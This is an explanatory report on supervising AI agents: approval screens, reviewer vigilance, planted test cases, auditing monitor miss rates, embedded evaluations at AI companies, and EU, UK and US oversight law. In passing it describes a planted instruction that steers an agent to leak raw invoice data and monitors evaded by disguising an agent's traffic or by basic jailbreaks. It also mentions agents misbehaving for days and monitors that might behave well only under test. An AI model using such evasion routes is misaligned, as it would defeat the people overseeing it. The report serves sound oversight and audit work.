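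A supervisor can replace many small decisions with a larger one by approving a plan, and Claude Code's users already reject plans far more often than single commands. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers began supervising before the agent started work, by revising its plan and suggesting solutions that steered it away from pitfalls. An approved plan does not cover what the agent does when the plan fails, so the supervisor still needs to check departures from it. Supervisors can also review work in batches, examining all the changes together after the agent completes a unit of work. This suits work that is easy to undo.

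Fewer prompts do not always save time. The standing rules in Yan's study cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants also had to write the rules. They spent 129 seconds in total, compared with 142 for people who approved every action. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Some actions look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the approval request gives the reviewer no reason to object.

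The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
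| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

In the invoice example, the reviewer reads on the last screen that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and can follow links to the steps that show this. The reviewer then decides whether that is allowed.

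Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the uncertainty range runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 more. People also rejected slightly more legitimate actions with the fuller screens, so they became more willing to object in general. They also became better at telling forbidden actions from legitimate ones, with *d*′ rising from about 1.3 with the first screen to 1.8 with the last.

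The last screen takes about 17 seconds longer than the first, which costs 28 cents if the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, and it catches an extra 31% of the forbidden actions. If we ignore the additional needless rejections, the last screen is worth the extra cost when the average expected loss per request (*pL*) is above about 90 cents. Spending the extra 28 cents on each of thousands of routine commands would be wasteful, but it is cheap for the few that a monitor escalates, so detailed screens work best in systems that rarely ask for approval.

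These catch rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because half of the requests were forbidden and nobody had time to get tired. The last screen also depends on a monitor that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would probably approve many of the rest because the screen would show nothing wrong. The last two screens did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, with people approving 7 of 30.

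### Keeping reviewers alert

People can start to rely on a system very quickly. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, according to Sánchez, the researchers gave just 10 correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility before introducing wrong ones. A common remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This doesn't reliably stop them from switching to a wrong answer, as the Milan radiologists showed, but it lets an organisation see which judgements the machine changed, and whether for better or worse, and so find out if its reviewers are adding anything. Reviewers must make a full unaided judgement every time, which makes sense for a mammogram but not for a routine command.

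The evidence for rotation and breaks is limited. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of declining vigilance, only four of which took place in real workplaces. One study of radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and another found none among 16 operators. Breaks are easy to arrange and a sensible precaution, but these studies do not establish how long a shift should be. Regular practice without the system is also a sensible precaution. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill, but an organisation that waits for proof may find that nobody can still do the work unaided.

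Planting known cases in a reviewer's workload has better experimental support. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when 2% of images contain a target instead of 50%, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and want more evidence before raising an alarm. Making people wait before answering has not solved this, nor has showing them the parts of an image they haven't looked at.

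In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T. When the researchers added 50 searches with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, students found more Ts in the ordinary searches, with no significant rise in false alarms. Scattering the extra searches worked about as well as grouping them in the middle. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

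The planted cases helped only with similar targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted searches. If a company plants only obvious deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting those but not leaked passwords.

For years, airports have used threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Many countries require it, partly because it measures performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they found 34% unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun seemed to pass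 through a shoe or was somewhere no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners learn to spot fakes, a high catch rate will be weak evidence that they can detect real threats.

When mistakes are expensive, adding planted cases costs little by comparison. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 actions, two of which are harmful. Adding 50 planted cases raises the share of harmful-looking cases from 0.2% to about 5% and costs $250 at $5 a review. If each real harm would cost $100,000, raising the detection rate by one percentage point would save $2,000 on average.

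### Rebuild supervision around people, or replace routine approval?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents reduces the attention and skill it requires. They want developers to give supervisors' needs as much weight as agents' abilities. They propose rotation, unaided practice, batch review and planted errors. They also suggest asking reviewers at high-stakes moments what evidence would change their minds, and watching for signs of inattention, such as review times that do not rise when the work gets more complex. In their view, the person who approves an action should not benefit from it or have productivity targets that reward quick approval. They acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it.

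Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that if developers count approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Approval rates would then rise while supervision got worse.

Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The three researchers reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent requires the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but the researchers respond that explanations can be wrong or increase unwarranted trust, and that no interface eliminates exhaustion. They concede that users may dislike designs that make them rely on AI less.

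Anthropic argues for replacing routine approval with an automatic check because so many users now approve by reflex or switch approval off that the realistic alternative is often no check. It also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though those users may have been more productive anyway. Hossain and colleagues' results provide some independent support. Their monitor, used as an automatic blocking check, cut the share of test runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 43.3% to 5.0%, with only a small loss of legitimate work.

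The two camps agree more than they appear to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend automatic checks for anything that does not require judgement, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. They disagree about how automating routine decisions affects the human supervisor. A supervisor who gets three important requests a day from an agent is less tired than one who gets 700 requests of all kinds, but may also know too little about the agent's work to judge those three well.

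The evidence supports using automatic checks for routine commands, because people catch so few of the dangerous ones. When the question is what the user wants, it supports asking them, with a prompt that explains the consequence. Nobody has shown that the full set of human-centred measures works for AI agents over months of use, and most of the ideas come from research on other kinds of automation. Still, an organisation that automates routine approval could use some of the time it saves for unaided practice and planted cases, because automation puts supervisors' skills at risk.

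Engineers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, a benefit that catch rates do not measure. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of this learning acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people usually review, but they expect that the trade-off may change as automation expands.

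## How is supervision audited, and what does the law require?

Most of what outsiders know about the supervision of AI agents comes from the companies that run it, and those companies choose which figures to publish. An auditor checks the figures independently. The law, however, mostly requires that a competent person be in a position to step in, so a company could comply even if its supervision failed to stop half of its agents' harmful actions.

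### The numbers an auditor needs

To audit the after-the-fact review of agents' work, someone has to measure five things:

1. the share of activity that a monitor examines
2. the share of planted harmful cases that the monitor flags
3. the share of those flags that get past the filters to a person
4. the share of the cases reaching a person that he or she acts on
5. the time from the harmful action to the response.

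The four shares multiply. Suppose agents run 1,000 harmful sessions.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the session | 99% | 990 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 891 |
| The filters pass it to a person | 80% | 713 |
| The person acts on it | 70% | 499 |

Half of the harmful sessions get no response, though none of the four shares looks alarming. A company that published only the first two could truthfully say that it flags 89% of harmful sessions. The table also helps in deciding what to fix. Raising the last share to 80% would lead to a response in 71 more sessions, compared with five more from raising coverage to 100%.

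Each share has to be measured on the cases that reach that stage. If an auditor tests human reviewers on blatant sabotage, but the cases they normally see are ambiguous, the 70% will be too high. It is safer to insert a test case at the first stage and follow it through to the last. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes measuring detection this way, using deliberately inserted flaws, and also measuring how long people take to review and fix them.

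Response time should be measured from the harmful action, not from the alert. AISI ended its runaway security tests within an hour of its alert, but the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. A median can also hide slow responses. If nine responses take ten minutes and one takes two days, the median is ten minutes, but the slow one may account for most of the damage.

Coverage is hard to audit because a company may not know what it fails to examine. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code and missed the work of helper agents entirely. Changing a single setting also made an agent's traffic look like something else, which greatly reduced the chance that a monitor would read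 it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would be unlikely to spot this flaw.

Records can have gaps even where a monitor is running. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early.

The automated filters that decide which flags reach a person get less attention than the monitors or the human reviewers, although they now make most of the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, so automated steps settle all but about one in 2,000 flags. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

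Pistillo and colleagues see the tiny share of flags that people review as a sign that human oversight is weakening. The share is not enough to show that, because most flags may be false and a good filter would discard them. But the filter has to be very good. If 40 of the week's 100,000 flags were real, a filter that picked 50 at random each week would show people a real one about once a year. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates filters without checking how this affects recall.

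### What a small test can establish

Auto mode's classifier missed nine of 52 real overreaching actions, or 17%. A different 52 actions would probably have given a different figure. If a monitor misses *m* of *n* independent cases and *p̂* = *m*/*n*, a standard 95% range for its true miss rate (the Wilson interval) is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

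For nine misses in 52, this gives a miss rate of about 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 9%, only about 4% of such tests would produce nine or more misses, and if it were 30%, only about 3% would produce nine or fewer. So the test can't distinguish a monitor that misses one dangerous action in ten from one that misses more than one in four.

Halving the margin of error in an estimated miss rate takes about four times as many cases. An auditor needs about 220 cases to estimate a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points, and about 1,360 to estimate it to within two points.

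A perfect score does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/*n*. No misses in 52 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. An auditor needs 300 cases without a miss to support a claim of "under 1%", and 3,000 for "under 0.1%". A single miss in 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

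The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and they often aren't. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt injections against auto mode and none succeeded, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If every run of a scenario had the same outcome, the repeats would add no information and the bound would be about 4%. The right bound for scenarios of this kind is somewhere between the two.

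Instead of planting cases, auditors could read a random sample of the sessions that a monitor passed. This uses real behaviour but reveals little about rare harm. An auditor who reads 3,000 unflagged sessions and finds no harm can conclude that at most about 0.1% of such sessions are harmful, assuming the auditor would have recognised it. Among a million unflagged sessions, about 1,000 could still be harmful.

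The last stage is usually the hardest to measure well because few cases reach it. With the shares in the table, about 71 of 100 planted cases would reach a person, and about 50 would lead to a response. The auditor could then estimate that the whole arrangement catches between 40% and 60% of such cases.

### Planted cases and real failures

A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate for the kinds of cases it includes, but it does not make those cases more like real failures.

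Suppose a monitor misses 2% of obvious sabotage and 50% of subtle sabotage. If a fifth of real sabotage is subtle, the monitor misses 11.6% overall. But if only a twentieth of the sabotage planted to test it is subtle, the measured miss rate will be about 4.4%. Planting 10,000 cases with the same mix would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 11.6%. Reporting the miss rate for each kind separately would at least let readers calculate an overall rate from their own guess about the mix.

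Test writers tend to plant the failures they have already thought of. Planted cases may also contain giveaways, such as the unrealistic guns in some airport X-ray tests, that make a monitor score better in the test than in use. Real incidents have neither problem, but an auditor can collect only the ones that somebody noticed.

The UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the choice of test cases, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*. In the study itself, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody should treat a measured miss rate as evidence about real use without a separate argument for why the test cases are informative. They say that how to make that argument convincingly is still an open problem.

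Anthropic's tests of the monitor it uses during training raise the same difficulty. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitor reliably detected about 90% of known ways of cheating on training tasks. In a harsher test, it missed about 40% of the cheating. Anthropic considers the harsher test unrealistically hostile, and it may be right about today's models. However, METR's employee found that basic jailbreaks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors for internal agents, even when the monitor was warned about the attack.

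In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its internal monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. Combining these methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real but include only known ones, simulated attacks depend on their writers' imagination, traffic audits rarely find serious harm, and red-teaming explores what an attacker could do more than what agents usually do. Good results on all four are much stronger evidence that a monitor works than a high score on one.

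### What outsiders can work out from published figures

GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their after-the-fact monitoring and concluded that outsiders could not judge from it how well the monitoring works overall. It recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report the fraction of artificial attacks that the monitoring sends to a person
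3. report the fraction of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make the artificial attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

These closely match the auditor's measurements. The second combines the monitor's recall with the filters', so a company can't report a strong monitor's recall and leave out a weak filter. Asking for coverage by type of deployment is also wise, since OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied only to coding traffic.

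The list omits the number of test cases, which readers need to calculate an uncertainty range. It also omits the false-alarm rate, which matters because a company can raise the second fraction by sending reviewers more cases of every kind, and tired reviewers may then escalate less.

The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow and to check. Publishing the attacks would let outsiders judge how realistic they are, but it would also help people, and perhaps future models, evade the monitor. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement can read them without that risk.

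### Auditors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues argue for *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually on the developer's premises. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access.

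An early example ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, separately from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to the company's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly estimated how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and looked for ways agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. It covered the system as it stood on 21 July, without the changes OpenAI was making at the time.

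Findings like these go out of date quickly because developers keep changing both agents and monitors. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove human steps. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so eliminating the wait could make sessions up to five times as fast. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

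Developers worry that audits could leak trade secrets or cause legal trouble. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an audit of AI monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, having them use company-managed laptops and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These clauses would undermine the audits, because companies would be most tempted to withdraw from those that went badly, and the published reports would make monitoring look better than it is.

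monika_j and Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, propose organising an assessment of monitoring around six claims that evaluators would test. One is that monitors run in every setting where the developer uses agents internally. Another is that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which agents operate inside the company but outside its control. The proposal also asks whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. Its purpose is to establish whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident properly. It leaves sandboxes and blocking checks aside.

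An evaluator can try to refute specific claims about a monitor, though some are much easier to refute than others. Finding a single unmonitored helper agent disproves a claim of full coverage. By planting rogue deployments, the evaluator can bound how often the monitor misses similar ones, but can't show that it would catch a new kind. Showing that a monitor is trustworthy is harder still, because one inclined to protect copies of itself might behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test.

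Apollo Research is trying out part of this approach at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), announced on 16 November, describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which readers would need to know to interpret a report that the team found nothing.

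The pilot gives Apollo Research far more time than earlier evaluators had. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which makes it easier to navigate the company but also makes Apollo less of an outsider. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

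### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The requirement applies to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Cars have separate approval rules, and a software company's coding agents are mostly outside the high-risk category.

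Article 14 is addressed to the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
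- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two checks help less than they appear to if both people start from the same high-confidence match on the screen.

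Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. It must monitor how the system operates, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

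Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. A hospital could train its radiologists, give them a working override button and keep the logs without measuring how many of the software's mistakes they correct.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to AI used for the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The Act's current consolidated text gives the deadlines now in force.

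#### A duty to be aware of a bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law they know of that names a cognitive bias. They find the choice of automation bias somewhat arbitrary. People who oversee AI have other biases too, including a tendency to reject a machine's correct advice, and the Act's legislative history does not explain why lawmakers chose this one.

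Their main criticism is that the provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices, where workload, staffing and habit all contribute to it. A provider can put a warning in the manual and still have no control over whether a caseworker gets two minutes per file or twenty.

Making people aware of automation bias may also be a weak remedy, since general warnings and training in AI have done little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias directly instead.

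They also doubt that anyone could prove a breach. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 10% of sound applications when they work alone and 16% when software recommends rejection. Then 6 of every 16 wrongful rejections made with the software are extra, but no applicant could show that their own was one of the six. For many official decisions, there isn't even an agreed right answer to compare with.

An auditor could still measure automation bias across many cases by planting wrong recommendations and comparing the resulting decisions with unaided ones. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and want both providers and deployers to be accountable. A standard could do this by requiring tests with planted errors.

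### When a person has to be involved in a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

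Much depends on the word "solely". If a bank employee signs off every refusal the software proposes, the bank may argue that a human made the decision. European data-protection authorities have said that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

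Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the restrictions on automated decisions but makes "meaningful human involvement" the test for whether those restrictions apply. Regulators will find this test hard to apply from records alone, because an employee who almost always agrees with the software may be careless or right. Planted errors would help distinguish the two cases here too.

Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22, so the applicant loses some rights. The organisation therefore gains from adding a reviewer even if that person changes almost no decisions.

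### American rules

The US state laws that apply most directly to AI developers deal more with disclosure and audits than with the people who supervise the systems. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply.

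As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant without learning how much harm its monitors miss. The state summaries could contain that information, but only if the developer has measured it.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to write a minimum standard for what developers disclose about handing over review and decisions to AI agents. Each company now reports voluntarily and uses its own measures, which makes it hard to compare companies or track one over time.

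California's privacy regulations, approved in 2025, define human involvement in decisions about individuals. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. This definition is more specific than the European wording and easier to audit, because an inspector can ask what other information the reviewer looked at.

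### Can required oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the best-known case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the requirements therefore do harm, because they reassure the public about systems that governments should perhaps not use at all and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for failures onto the staff who operate them.

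Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, accident investigators criticised the company's supervision of its test drivers, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

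The AI Act requires *effective* oversight by people with competence, training and authority, so a person who simply approves everything does not satisfy it. Its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual they assign to the task. This is a fair reply to the charge that the law accepts token oversight, but it depends on regulators being able to tell whether oversight is effective, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be difficult.

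Another reply is that catching errors is not the only reason to involve a person. Someone whose loan application fails may know that the records are out of date and can tell a human reviewer, who can correct them. Such an appeal can help even if the reviewer would not have spotted the mistake alone, as long as the applicant knows about the decision and has time to challenge it.

The evidence supports Green's premise for people who approve an agent's commands, but not for radiologists who read mammograms with AI. This difference between tasks is a reason to demand, as Green does, evidence about the particular task before relying on a supervisor. But much of that evidence can be gathered only once the system is in use. An agency could therefore start with a small trial, plant known errors, and expand the system only if its staff catch enough of them.
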